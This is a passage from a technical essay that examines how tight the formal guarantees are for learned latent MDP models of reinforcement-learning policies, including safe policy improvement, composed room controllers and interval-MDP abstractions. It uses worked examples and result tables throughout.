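| CartPole | 39.6 | 790 times too high |
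| MountainCar | 37.8 | 760 times too high |
| Acrobot | 64.3 | 1,290 times too high |
| LunarLander | 13.0 | 260 times too high |
| Pendulum | 53.4 | 1,070 times too high |

Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so none of these bounds rules anything out. CartPole's bound allows its discounted probability of failure to be anything from 0 to 0.99. As in the failure example, a bound of 0.05 needs a loss of about 0.0005. To show that CartPole's probability is below 0.05, given a computed value of 0.032, the gap must be at most 0.018 and the loss at most 0.0002. These figures are for the average state. The check starts from the initial state, which can need an even smaller loss.

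A better proof would not help much. If the measured losses held in every state, Lobel and Parr's formula, the tightest of its kind, would bound the gap at 0.93 for LunarLander and between 0.97 and 0.99 for the other tasks. Even with this formula, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 would require a loss of about 0.0005, so the models would have to predict their next codes hundreds of times better.

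A lower discount factor makes the bound smaller, but it also shortens the period the check covers. The bound can be informative only if γ is below 1 − L_P, which is 0.87 for LunarLander and 0.35 for Acrobot. At γ = 0.87, a failure 20 steps away has a weight of only 0.06.

### Do the losses bound the distance by themselves?

Delgrange and colleagues make a stronger claim in the VAE-MDP paper. After reporting transition losses between 0.2 and 0.6, they write that these values are "guaranteed to upper bound the expected bisimulation distance" and the difference in value. If so, the guarantees would be weak but still informative, because a bound of 0.2 rules out any larger distance.

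The claim doesn't follow from their theorem, which multiplies the transition loss by γ/(1 − γ). This factor is at most 1 only if γ is at most ½.

The claim is also false in general. In the failure example with a reset, the transition loss is 0.0099, but at γ = 0.99 the average gap in discounted failure probability is 0.165, about 17 times as large.

For the reward version of the metric, the sum of the two losses can be a valid bound if all codes have nearly the same reward. At γ = 0.99, a difference of at most about 0.01 between any two latent rewards is enough. But a failed state may then earn almost the same reward as a safe one, so a bound on the reward distance gives little information about failures.

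### The losses as a measure of confidence

In the WAE-MDP paper, Delgrange and colleagues call the bounds a "confidence metric" and report the value gap as additional evidence. On this view, the losses are useful for comparing and choosing between models, whether or not the final bound is below 1. Delgrange wrote in 2026 that current estimators of abstraction error are "conservative and often static". The bounds on returns are certainly conservative. With the largest possible Lipschitz constant, CartPole's losses give a bound of about 3,960 on the value gap, while the observed gap was 3.71.

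Whether a value gap of 3.71 is small depends on the scale of the rewards. The theory assumes rewards between −½ and ½, so discounted returns at γ = 0.99 span a range of 100. The paper doesn't say whether the value gaps use this scale. The scale makes little difference for CartPole, MountainCar and Acrobot, where the standard rewards already span a range of about 1, so their gaps are 2–4% of the possible range.

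The scale matters more for Pendulum. Its gap is 4.3% of the range if the rewards were rescaled, but about 0.3% in the original units, where the penalty for a single step can reach 16. LunarLander's gap is tiny on either scale.

So the latent MDPs predict returns far better than the bounds guarantee. It is less clear that they predict failures well. A value gap of 3.7% of the range corresponds to an error of 0.037 in a probability. An error that large in CartPole's failure probability would exceed the computed probability of 0.032. The same is true of MountainCar and Acrobot, and of Pendulum if its rewards were rescaled. Only LunarLander's value gap is small compared with its failure probability.

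The return may also not depend on whether the event we care about occurs. CartPole gives the same reward at every step until the episode ends, so a cart that drifts past the unsafe position and comes back loses no reward.

The losses are not a reliable guide to the value gaps across tasks either. Acrobot has the highest transition loss but the second-smallest gap. Within a task, Delgrange and colleagues found that the gap fell quickly during training and then settled, as one would expect if lower losses make the model more accurate. This supports using the losses to choose between models of the same task. Their appendix also states that reachability probabilities in the two processes are close because of the bisimulation guarantees, but this doesn't follow, because with losses this high the guarantees are consistent with any difference between the probabilities.

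A direct test would run the distilled policy in the real environment and compare how often the property holds with the predicted probability. The WAE-MDP paper doesn't report this comparison. In the later work on combined controllers, the predicted and observed probabilities were close in one test and far apart in another.

By Hoeffding's inequality, about 30,000 independent episodes are enough to estimate a discounted failure probability to within 0.01 with 99.5% confidence, without a latent model or a transition loss. For a single property from a single starting point, this guarantee is much stronger than the bound. The latent MDP is more useful for questions that would each need new simulations, such as how risk differs between codes, or for finding the codes through which most failures pass.

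### Discounted and ordinary probabilities

Even if the latent MDPs were exact, the results would be *discounted* probabilities, which can be much smaller than ordinary ones. In the four-code example above, the discounted probability of becoming unsafe from upright is 0.176, and the ordinary probability is 0.308.

If every failure happens within N steps, each has a weight of at least γᴺ. The ordinary probability is then at most the discounted one divided by γᴺ. At γ = 0.99, a failure at step 200 has a weight of 0.134, so CartPole's 0.032 is compatible with an ordinary probability of up to 0.032/0.134, or 0.24. The standard versions of CartPole end an episode after 200 or 500 steps, and neither paper by Delgrange and colleagues states the limit. The table shows the largest ordinary probability that each result allows:

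| Task | Discounted | Ordinary, 200-step limit | Ordinary, 500-step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.032 | 0.24 | 1 |
| MountainCar | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| LunarLander | 0.070 | 0.52 | 1 |
| Pendulum | 0.035 | 0.26 | 1 |

With a limit of 344 steps or more, CartPole's result would be compatible even with a policy that fails late in every episode.

The upper limit is pessimistic for CartPole, because some failures probably happen early, but it should be close to the truth for Acrobot. An Acrobot episode normally ends when the arm reaches its goal or time runs out, so every failure happens at the time limit. In the common version with 500 steps, a policy that never reached the goal would have a discounted failure probability of only 0.0066, so the reported 0.0022 would mean that the policy fails in a third of episodes.

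### The time limit

These conversions rely on the latent MDP ending episodes at the right time, but its codes don't record elapsed time, so it can only model the end as a random event. Suppose every Pendulum episode lasts exactly 200 steps and a bad policy always ends outside the safe region. The true discounted probability of this failure is 0.134. A latent MDP that resets with probability 1/200 at each step matches the average episode length but gives 0.331, because many of its episodes end early and early failures are discounted less.

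The missing clock also increases the transition loss. If the codes carry no information about the time, the random resets alone cause a loss of about 0.01. A model that never resets has a loss of 0.005, but it assigns this failure a probability of 0. Both losses are at least ten times the 0.0005 required for a guarantee of 0.05, even if the model predicts everything else perfectly.

Raising γ would bring the discounted probability closer to the ordinary one. At γ = 0.9999, a failure at step 200 has a weight of 0.98, but the transition loss must then be about 0.000005 to give a bound of 0.05.

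For tasks with a fixed time limit, it is better to let the model checker count the steps. We remove the time limit from the environment, learn a latent MDP of the motion alone, and run value iteration with γ = 1 for exactly 200 rounds. The result is the ordinary probability of failing within 200 steps. Since there are only 200 steps on which the two processes can separate, the error at the starting state is at most the sum of the expected transition errors over those steps:

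Gap ≤ e₀ + e₁ + … + e₁₉₉

Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 then requires an average transition error of at most 0.00025 over the 200 steps. That is about half the loss that the discounted bound requires at γ = 0.99, but this guarantee applies to an ordinary probability from the actual starting state. With CartPole's measured loss of 0.4, the errors would sum to about 80, so this method also needs a far more accurate model.

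## What happens to the guarantee when the policy changes

The averaged bounds cover only the distilled policy, on the states it visits. They do not cover the original neural network, even if it earns the same return. If the two policies choose different actions with probability 0.01 in every state, the probability that they agree on all of 100 steps is only about 0.37, so the original may fail much more or less often than the distilled policy. To use the guarantee, an engineer has to deploy the distilled policy.

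The guarantee also stops holding if someone trains the distilled policy further. The latent MDP is an attractive place to do this because trying out a policy there takes almost no compute.

### A shortcut that the model gets wrong

Suppose a delivery robot makes trips of ten steps. On each trip it can take a corridor or a shortcut, and its current policy takes the shortcut once in 1,000 trips. Half of the shortcut trips end in a collision, but the latent MDP predicts that the shortcut is always safe. Its other predictions are correct.

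The prediction is wrong on one step in 10,000, with an error of ½, so the transition loss is 0.00005. At γ = 0.99, the average gap in discounted collision probability is at most 0.005. This guarantee is correct and useful for the current policy.

Now suppose the shortcut saves energy, and we search the latent MDP for the safe policy that uses the least energy. The policy we find always takes the shortcut. Its collision probability per trip is 0 in the latent MDP but ½ in reality. The transition loss under this policy is 0.05, 1,000 times the measured value.

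Optimization tends to find such errors because it steers the new policy toward regions that the model wrongly predicts to be good. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange and colleagues call this the *out-of-trajectory* problem. In their example, the model predicts a reward of 20 in a region where all the real rewards are negative.

A new policy can also make the encoder unsuitable. In another of their examples, the process moves to a common state 90% of the time and a rare one 10% of the time. The old policy almost always takes an action that works equally well in both, so giving them the same code is reasonable. A different action earns 2 in the common state but loses 20 in the rare one. If the policy switches to this action for the shared code, its expected reward is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2. A better policy would treat the two states differently, but the old policy's data give the encoder almost no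 reason to separate them.

### A bound from the old policy's data

We could run the new policy in the real environment and measure the losses again, but we would discover the robot's collisions only after they happened. Safe policy improvement (SPI) aims to guarantee before deployment that a new policy is not much worse than the old one. Delgrange and colleagues achieve this by keeping the new policy close to the old one.

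For some constant C between 1 and 2, the ratio π′(a | s)/π(a | s) of the new policy's action probability to the old policy's must lie between 2 − C and C for each action in every state. The new policy also can't use an action that the old one never uses. With C = 1.01, an action's probability can change from 0.5 to anything between 0.495 and 0.505, and a robot's probability of taking a shortcut can rise from 0.001 to at most 0.00101.

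The proof adapts the recursion behind the averaged bounds. We still average over the states that the old policy visits, but now let the new policy choose the actions. If D is the largest ratio, the new policy chooses each action at most D times as often as the old one, so every average error grows by a factor of at most D:

Average gap ≤ D · (L_R + γ · K_V · L_P) + γD · (average gap)

If γD is below 1, we can solve this for the average gap:

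Average gap ≤ (L_R + γ · K_V · L_P) / (1/D − γ)

With D = 1, this is the earlier bound for an unchanged policy. To bound the gap at the start of an episode, the theorem divides by γ and multiplies by N, the old policy's average episode length.

### How small the updates must be

The condition D < 1/γ is very restrictive for long tasks. The last column below shows the minimum number of updates needed to raise an action's probability from 0.001 to 0.5.

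| γ | Limit on the ratio, 1/γ | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 28 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 1.0101 | 619 |
| 0.999 | 1.0010 | 6,212 |

*Proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a widely used training method, uses clipping to remove the incentive to push the ratio outside a range around 1, commonly with an upper limit of 1.2. The theorem covers a ratio of 1.2 only if γ is below 0.83. At γ = 0.83, an event 20 steps away has a weight of about 0.02.

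The bound also loosens well before the limit. At γ = 0.99, it multiplies the losses by 100 for an unchanged policy, by 199 at D = 1.005 and by 10,100 at D = 1.01.

Small updates do help with the shortcut. As its probability rises by about 1% per update, the robot's new data contain more shortcut trips, and the measured loss rises. By the time the robot takes the shortcut on one trip in 100, the loss is 0.0005, ten times its original value. If we measure the loss again after each update, the bound therefore worsens long before collisions become common.

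### Guaranteed improvement

Suppose the latent MDP predicts that the new policy will improve the return by some amount. The real improvement can be smaller by at most the gap for the new policy plus the gap for the old one:

ζ = N · (L_R/γ + K_V · L_P) · ( 1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ) )

With γ = 0.99, D = 1.005, episodes of 200 steps, perfect reward predictions and a transition loss of 0.0001, ζ is about 6 for a discounted probability, where K_V is 1. This guarantees nothing, because a probability can't improve by more than 1.

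As with the earlier bound for the initial state, most of the factor N is avoidable. The new policy can make any particular sequence of t + 1 actions at most D^(t+1) times as likely, so

Gap at the start ≤ γD · ( e₀ + γD · e₁ + (γD)² · e₂ + … )

where e_t is the old policy's expected transition error after t steps. If every e_t is 0.0001, the gap is at most 0.020 for the new policy and 0.010 for the old one. A predicted improvement of more than 0.03 would then be certain to be real. But an update with D = 1.005 changes each action's probability by at most 0.5%, which can shift a discounted probability by at most about 0.025 at γ = 0.99. The latent MDP can therefore never predict an improvement of 0.03 from such an update, and a useful guarantee would need an even smaller loss. The losses in the five WAE-MDP models, between 0.13 and 0.65, were more than 1,000 times too high.

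Delgrange and colleagues also give a version with estimated losses, for latent models with discrete codes. By the formula in their proof, the same example needs about 35 trillion transitions to keep the sampling error in ζ below 0.05 with 99.5% confidence. That number is for a single update, and the table above shows that a large change of policy takes hundreds of updates.

Suppose we draw two states from the old policy's visits. Another theorem, about the encoder, gives a minimum probability that their values under the new policy differ by at most K_V times the distance between their codes, plus a margin. With the numbers above and a margin of 0.1, that minimum is 0.21. Because the bound can fail for some pairs, a sufficiently rare dangerous state can still share a code with a harmless one.

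### The algorithm and its tests

The training algorithm, DeepSPI, builds on PPO, which estimates each action's *advantage*, or how much better the action is than the policy's average choice, and makes actions with a high advantage more likely. Delgrange and colleagues explain in their 2026 conference slides that simply adding the model losses to PPO's objective can change the policy's actions by more than PPO's clipping allows, because the losses change the encoder and therefore the codes that the policy receives.

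DeepSPI instead subtracts the model's prediction errors from the advantage before clipping:

Adjusted advantage = advantage − α_R · (reward error) − α_P · (transition error)

The clipping then limits changes to the encoder as well as to the policy. It also makes actions less attractive when the model predicts their outcomes badly. But clipping only removes the incentive to exceed the limit, so the theorem's condition may still fail.

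The first test was a maze with 16 states. The agent saw the states as images and encoded them with at most 256 codes. It enters a top corridor with probability 0.8 or a bottom one with probability 0.2, and earns 1 for each step to the right. In the last cell of each corridor, moving up earns about 5.3 in the top one and loses about 47 in the bottom one. PPO gave both last cells the same code and learned to always go right, for a return of 4.8. DeepSPI gave them different codes and reached 8.0, the return of the policy that moves up only in the top corridor.

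For this test, Delgrange and colleagues set DeepSPI's clipping range according to the limit 1/γ. PPO kept its default range and had no model losses, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the smaller updates or the losses separated the cells. The dangerous corridor was also fairly common, occurring in one episode in five.

The larger test used 57 Atari games with added randomness. DeepSPI scored higher overall than both PPO and PPO with the DeepMDP losses added separately. Its transition loss averaged 0.14 lower than DeepMDP's (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22), while the reward losses didn't differ significantly. A DeepSPI run took about an hour, compared with 17 minutes for PPO.

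The Atari settings don't meet the theorem's condition, although the paper's abstract says that DeepSPI achieves these results "while retaining theoretical guarantees". With γ = 0.99, the limit on the ratio is 1.0101, but a clipping range of 0.1 lets it reach 1.1. The latent states were also continuous, so a model checker couldn't have enumerated them.

Neither test trained the policy inside the model, which is where the improvement guarantee would matter most. A variant called DreamSPI did, using imagined runs of eight steps. It made progress in several games, but its median score was below the baselines. Its latent code was as large as Dreamer's, so a model checker couldn't have enumerated its states either.

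### Composing policies for separate rooms

*Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* handles changing tasks by dividing the environment into rooms and training a policy for each exit direction, together with a latent model. For a new task, a planner only chooses which of these policies to use in each room. Because it can't create an untested policy, it has fewer opportunities to exploit errors in the models.

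The user must supply a map, a graph with a vertex for each room and an edge for each connection, and specify the starting room, the target, the unsafe states and the states that count as each exit. The movements inside a room can remain unknown if a simulator is available. The method also requires entrance distributions, which describe where the agent is likely to appear when it enters a room from each direction and where any moving obstacles will be. In the 2024 preprint, Delgrange and colleagues estimated these distributions by running a planner that chose directions at random.

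The planner has to track which room the agent came from, because the policy for the right-hand exit, for example, might be safe from one entrance but run into an obstacle from another. Each state of the planning problem therefore consists of the previous room and the current room. Nine rooms in a 3 × 3 square give 24 such pairs, plus one state for failure, however large the rooms are.

In this small MDP, choosing an exit leads to the next room with a probability equal to the room policy's discounted probability of leaving safely by that exit, and otherwise to failure. These discounted probabilities can be multiplied along a route. If the agent leaves one room after three steps and the next after another three, the discounts multiply to γ³ · γ³ = γ⁶, which is the correct discount for the whole route. A standard algorithm can then find the planner with the highest probability of reaching the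 target.

### Lifting the guarantees from rooms to the whole task

Training in a room might start from random positions, while the composed controller always enters through a door. The controller therefore visits the room's states with different frequencies than in training, so the average loss measured there may not apply. Changing a policy causes the same problem, but here each room's policy is unchanged.

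The theorem deals with it by requiring that training in each room covers every state that the composed controller keeps visiting there. For some constant K, the difference between the real and predicted values at the start is then at most

(L_I + K · L_P) / (ξ(reset) · (1 − γ))

Here L_P is the average transition loss over the rooms and directions that the controller uses, and ξ(reset) is the frequency of the reset state. The *entrance loss* L_I is the average total variation distance between the real and predicted distributions over codes when the agent enters a room.

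The theorem proves that K exists but doesn't give its value, which can be large. If a doorway makes up one in 1,000 visits during training but one in 20 under the controller, errors there count 50 times as much. Even with K = 1, no entrance loss and a reset every 200 steps, the lowest measured loss of 0.32 gives a bound of 6,400 at γ = 0.99, which is useless as a numerical guarantee on a probability. The theorem still shows that improving the rooms' models separately brings the predictions for the whole task closer to reality, provided the entrance loss also falls.

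### Results on larger maps

The experiments used a grid world with moving adversaries and a map for the video game Doom. The same four policies, one per direction, were used in all the rooms. In this table, the first row for each environment has the same number of rooms as in training, and later rows reuse the same policies and latent models with larger maps or more adversaries.

| Environment | Rooms | Adversaries | Lives | Success rate | Predicted, discounted | Observed, discounted |
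|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 9 | 11 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid | 9 | 11 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid | 25 | 23 | 3 | 0.49 | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| Grid | 25 | 23 | 5 | 0.57 | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid | 49 | 47 | 7 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| Doom | 8 | 8 | – | 0.89 | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom | 8 | 14 | – | 0.78 | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom | 8 | 20 | – | 0.39 | 0.087 | 0.069 |

The controllers worked well on several maps, but their success rate fell to 3% with 49 rooms. The Doom predictions stayed close to the observed values even with more than twice as many adversaries.

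The grid-world predictions were much too high, probably because the latent model moves through the rooms far too quickly. In the second row, the controller reached the target in 70% of runs, but its discounted value was only 0.010, so the successful runs must have taken more than 400 steps on average. The predicted value of 0.434 corresponds to an arrival after at most 83 steps, if all runs arrive at the same time.

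Reusing a latent model also requires the rooms to behave as they did when we measured its losses. Adding adversaries changes the transition probabilities, so the old measurements no longer apply, even if the predictions remain good. Adversaries also move between rooms, and damage carries over, so what the agent meets when it enters a room can depend on its earlier route. The planner's model uses only the last room.

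### Updating the certificate during learning

Delgrange proposed in 2026 that an agent should update its estimate of the model's error as it learns. In his example, a warehouse robot trains mainly in one corridor and then finds a promising shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because its training data doesn't include the forklifts there. A verifier with an up-to-date record of where the model has been tested would mark the route as uncertified.

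The agent would also use these local error estimates to decide how to act. It could plan many steps ahead where the model is reliable, but would plan over fewer steps, reject a risky policy update or collect more data where the estimated error is high. The proposal also includes a language model that writes small models of unfamiliar situations as programs. A model checker such as Storm would test these programs and return them for correction.

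The paper is an agenda without experiments, but some of its components exist. Researchers have built latent models with measured errors, proved the Deep SPI theorems and composed room policies. DeepSPI recomputes its model losses on fresh data from the current policy, but it uses them for training, not as a certificate. Delgrange acknowledges that work on safe policy improvement still lacks practical algorithms that use the world model to choose actions. The adaptive certificate and the complete loop between learning and verification remain proposals.

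Other agents respond to model errors in simpler ways. For example, *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) uses an adaptive switching mechanism to deal with errors in a world model.

An adaptive certificate would need a lot of data from the places the agent has avoided. To show with 99.5% confidence that the transition loss on the shortcut is below 0.001, we would need about 5,300 independent test trips, even if the model predicted every one perfectly. We would have to restart the count whenever training changed the model's predictions for the shortcut. A simulator could supply these trips easily, but it would have to include the forklifts.

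## Finite abstractions with worst-case guarantees

To get a guarantee that holds at every state, and not only on average over the states one policy visits, an engineer can divide the state space into cells and record the full range of behaviour inside each one. The cells become the states of a finite model called an *abstraction*, which is *sound* if it allows everything the real process can do.

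### From cells to intervals

An *interval MDP* gives every transition a lower and an upper bound on its probability instead of a single value. It contains the target process if, for every point in a cell and every action, the true probability of moving to each cell lies within these bounds. When the dynamics are known, we can set the bounds to the smallest and largest probabilities over all points in the cell.

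Suppose a cart's position x is between 0 and 2 metres, and the cart fails if it reaches 2. At each step the controller halves x, and then a gust adds a random distance, uniform between 0 and 1.25 metres. We use two cells, "near" (x below 1) and "far" (x from 1 to 2). From x = 0, the next position is uniform between 0 and 1.25, so the cart stays in the near cell with probability 0.8. From just below x = 1, it is uniform between 0.5 and 1.75, and the probability falls to 0.4. The other intervals follow in the same way:

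| From | To near | To far | To failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.4–0.8 | 0.2–0.6 | 0 |
| Far | 0–0.4 | 0.6–0.8 | 0–0.2 |

To bound the probability of failure from above, we run value iteration and, in each cell, use the worst distribution that fits the intervals. We find it by giving every successor its lower probability and then assigning the rest in order of failure probability, highest first. From the far cell, the lower probabilities add up to 0.6. Of the remaining 0.4, at most 0.2 can go to failure, so the other 0.2 goes to the far cell.

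| Steps | Upper bound, near | Upper bound, far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.120 | 0.360 |
| 3 | 0.264 | 0.488 |

For the lower bound, we assign the remaining probability in the opposite order. The far cell's interval for failure starts at 0, so the lower bound is 0 from both cells. From any starting point in either cell, the true probability of failing within three steps lies between the two bounds.

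The highest true probability in the near cell is 0.029, so the upper bound of 0.264 is correct but about nine times too high. The calculation assumes the cart starts every step at the right-hand edge of its cell. Smaller cells reduce the overestimate. With four half-metre cells, the upper bounds for the two halves of the near cell are 0.048 and 0.104.

Intervals also allow some combinations of probabilities that never occur together. For example, the intervals for the far cell allow a 0.2 probability of moving to the near cell together with a 0.2 probability of failure, but any point with that failure probability has no chance of reaching the near cell. In *Beyond Interval MDPs*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) reduce this problem by also bounding the probability of reaching groups of cells. An *uncertain MDP* is more general still and allows any set of distributions for each cell and action.

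With separate intervals for each action, the guarantee covers every policy that chooses its actions by cell, so it still holds if one such policy replaces another. The delivery robot's untested shortcut from the previous section would have a collision interval of 0 to 1. The upper bound for a policy that always took the shortcut would then be 1, which is correct given the lack of evidence.

### Learning the intervals from data

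When the dynamics are unknown, we sample transitions from only a few points in a cell and need an assumption to cover the rest. The usual assumption is a known Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the next state can change per unit change in the current state, for the same noise. In the cart example this constant is 0.5. Suppose we see the cart move from 0.5 to 0.9. With the same gust, a cart starting anywhere in the near cell would have landed between 0.65 and 1.15. This range overlaps both cells, so the sample counts towards both cells' upper probabilities but not their lower ones. We then widen the bounds by a statistical margin to allow for the limited number of samples.

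*Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) shows how to learn an interval MDP from such transitions without observing the noise. The number of intervals grows quickly with dimension. In four dimensions with 20 cells per axis, each cell-action pair needs up to 160,000 intervals.

Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, estimate the intervals separately for each coordinate of the next state, which reduces their number from 160,000 to 4 × 20 = 80. The number of cells stays the same. They tested this on five systems, the largest of which was a four-dimensional planar robot. Compared with an ordinary interval MDP, the method used up to 23 times less memory and raised the guaranteed probability of success by up to 25 percentage points. The memory saving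 is much smaller than the factor of 2,000 in the calculation above, probably because an ordinary table can leave out transitions with probability zero.

The method requires noise that is independent across coordinates and a known Lipschitz constant for each coordinate. A gust that pushes both a cart and its pole would violate independence, although a change of coordinates can sometimes restore it. Under these assumptions, the guarantee holds for a finite number of samples at a chosen confidence level.

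### Choosing the cell width

Zhang and Soudjani (2025), in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, estimate the Lipschitz constant from data too. Their constant L limits how quickly the probability density of the next state changes with the current state. To keep the error from dividing the space below ε over T steps, the largest distance between two points in a cell must be at most

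δ = ε / (T · L · A)

where A is the size of the region that the specification concerns. For a unit square with L = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, a horizon of 5 steps gives δ = 0.1, which requires 225 square cells. A horizon of 100 steps gives δ = 0.005 and about 80,000 cells. In a four-dimensional unit cube with the same L, the longer horizon requires 25.6 billion.

The density also has to be estimated accurately. The estimation error shrinks as n^(−1/(3+d)) for n samples and d dimensions, so halving it takes 32 times as much data in two dimensions and 2,048 times in eight. In a one-dimensional example with a true L of 0.097, the lower and upper bounds on L were 0.022 and 0.175 with 10,000 samples, and 0.057 and 0.142 with 100,000.

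Zhang and Soudjani tested the method on systems with one or two dimensions, including a bistable switch that has to reach a target within a few steps while avoiding an obstacle. The verification error fell as they added data. The method doesn't require knowing the noise distribution, and it worked even with Cauchy noise, which produces frequent extreme values. It does assume that the density is smooth and that rough limits on its derivatives are known.

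Their guarantee is weaker than containment. The intervals use the smallest and largest estimated probabilities in each cell, with no margin for estimation error, so the true probabilities can lie outside them. The theorem bounds the resulting error only asymptotically, omitting terms that vanish as the number of samples grows, so it shows that the method converges but doesn't certify the result from a particular dataset.

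### Sets of distributions from conditional mean embeddings

Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) build an uncertain MDP instead in *Data-Driven Control via Conditional Mean Embeddings*. They represent a distribution by a smooth function, the average of bell-shaped curves centred on its possible outcomes. The distance between two such functions measures how different the distributions are. A *conditional mean embedding* maps the current state and action to the function for the next state's distribution, and can be learned from sampled transitions.

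For each cell and action, the uncertain MDP allows every distribution over next cells whose function is within ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ of the function learned for the cell's centre. The three terms cover the learning error, the variation of the learned function within a cell, and the error from treating all outcomes in a cell as its centre. By the triangle inequality, the allowed set contains the true distribution from every point in the cell.

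Gracia and Lahijanian tested the method on a temperature controller with one state variable, using 7,000 samples per action. The controller had to keep the temperature between 19 and 22 for 15 steps. The table shows averages over the starting cells.

| Cells | Guaranteed probability of staying safe | Observed probability | Time to compute the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.064 | 0.991 | 12 seconds |
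| 100 | 0.300 | 0.992 | 30 seconds |
| 500 | 0.612 | 0.989 | 31 minutes |
| 1,000 | 0.712 | 0.990 | 3.7 hours |

The guarantee improves with smaller cells partly because ε₃ falls from about 0.86 with 35 cells to 0.03 with 1,000. Computing the policy is slow because every update requires solving a convex optimization problem for each cell and action, whereas an update for an interval MDP only requires sorting the successors.

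These guarantees depend on ε₁, and the paper doesn't explain how it obtained the values it used, which range from 0.023 to 0.09. It proves an explicit bound for systems with a known Lipschitz constant, but one term of that bound is 10/√7000, or about 0.12, even if all 7,000 samples start from the same point. The bound therefore can't justify the values in the experiment, and the guaranteed probabilities hold only if the learning error was that small.

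### A latent space that keeps every possible successor

In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) reduce the number of dimensions before dividing the space into cells. Their target process is deterministic, with a fixed controller that can be a neural network, so the policy does not have to be distilled.

States with the same code can have different next codes. In an example from Reed and colleagues, (x, y) moves to (x + y, 0.1x − y) and the code is z = x + y. The states (0, 1) and (1, 0) both have the code 1, but their next codes are 0 and 1.1. An ordinary latent model would predict one value or an average. Reed and colleagues instead predict a set that contains all possible next codes.

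They use a *convex* encoder, in which each output is a convex function of the input. With some further restrictions on the network, the states that share a code form one connected set, and so do their possible next codes if the dynamics are continuous. Reed and colleagues then build the abstraction as follows:

1. Encode samples from each unsafe region, enclose the codes in a convex shape, and enlarge it by a margin. The goal region is made smaller instead, so that only goal states can have codes in it.
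2. Learn the sets of next codes with a Gaussian process, a regression method that also gives error bounds.
3. Divide the latent space into cells and draw a transition from each cell to every cell that it might reach, allowing for the error bounds.

The result has transitions but no probabilities. If the assumptions hold and every path from a cell reaches the goal safely, so does every original state encoded in that cell. A cell without this property may still be safe.

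| Original dimensions | Latent dimensions | Share of latent space verified |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 100% |
| 6 | 2 | 100% |
| 6, with an obstacle | 2 | 47% |
| 26 | 2 | 48% |

In the six-dimensional system without the obstacle, a grid on the original space verified only states that were already in the goal, even after 51 minutes. With the obstacle, the latent abstraction marked some cells as certain to fail, but only about 40% of the runs from those cells hit the obstacle, and the others reached the goal.

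The largest system is a robot that moves in a plane and has 24 distance sensors. Since the obstacles are fixed, the readings depend only on the robot's position, so two dimensions are enough in principle. Removing this redundancy is still useful, because many controllers receive far more measurements than the system has independent state variables. But the test doesn't show that the method can compress 26 independent variables to two.

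Reed and colleagues' guarantee also depends on the strong assumptions that the learned kernel represents the latent dynamics accurately and that its error can be bounded, for example from a Lipschitz constant. The margin in step 1 is another weakness. If states filled a 26-dimensional ball, even 500,000 samples would typically leave gaps of about 0.6 of its radius. Under the published formula, the margin shrinks as if there were only two dimensions. That may be reasonable for the robot, because Reed and colleagues sampled only physically possible states, but it doesn't seem valid for states that fill the original space. Random transitions remain an open problem for the method.

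### Grids compared with learned codes

Without such compression, a grid quickly becomes too large. This table compares 20 cells per axis with the learned codes of the WAE-MDP models:

| Task | Numbers per state | Grid cells | Latent states |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 160,000 | 512 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 25.6 billion | 16,384 |

Two of LunarLander's state variables only record whether each leg touches the ground, so 256 million cells would be enough. CartPole's grid is manageable if most transitions are impossible, but a dense table with two bounds per transition would take 410 GB per action.

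The comparison favours the latent models because it leaves out accuracy. At these sizes, their averaged bounds guaranteed nothing. A 512-cell grid for CartPole would have fewer than five cells per axis, and its intervals would probably be too wide to be useful.

Computing intervals for the learned codes would not solve the problem either. In the earlier track example, the system stays in its cell from some positions and leaves from others, so the intervals for staying and leaving both run from 0 to 1. The interval MDP then allows the system to stay forever, so the lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal is 0, even though the ordinary latent MDP's prediction was close to the truth. Reed and colleagues had the same problem when they divided their three-dimensional system into cells without compressing it. Slow-moving variables appeared able to stay in one cell forever, so they could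 not use the learned abstraction to verify that the system reached its goal.

Long horizons also weaken worst-case guarantees. Suppose we see no failures in 1,000 samples from a cell. With 99.5% confidence, the failure probability per step is at most 0.0053, but at that rate the probability of failing within 200 steps could be as high as 0.65. A bound that holds for every cell and action at once must be even looser, unless a known limit on the noise rules out failure in most cells.

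A worst-case abstraction also needs samples from the whole region, including dangerous states that a good policy avoids. For CartPole's grid, 1,000 samples per cell and action would total 320 million.

Unlike the averaged losses, the abstraction also needs a smoothness assumption about the target process. Samples alone cannot confirm this assumption, since a narrow obstacle may lie between them. An engineer can often derive a Lipschitz constant for a cart with known mechanics, but this is much harder for camera images or contact with the ground. If the assumption holds, the abstraction bounds undiscounted probabilities from every starting state. Too little data or too coarse a grid then widens the bounds without making them wrong, apart from the small chance that the statistical margins fail.
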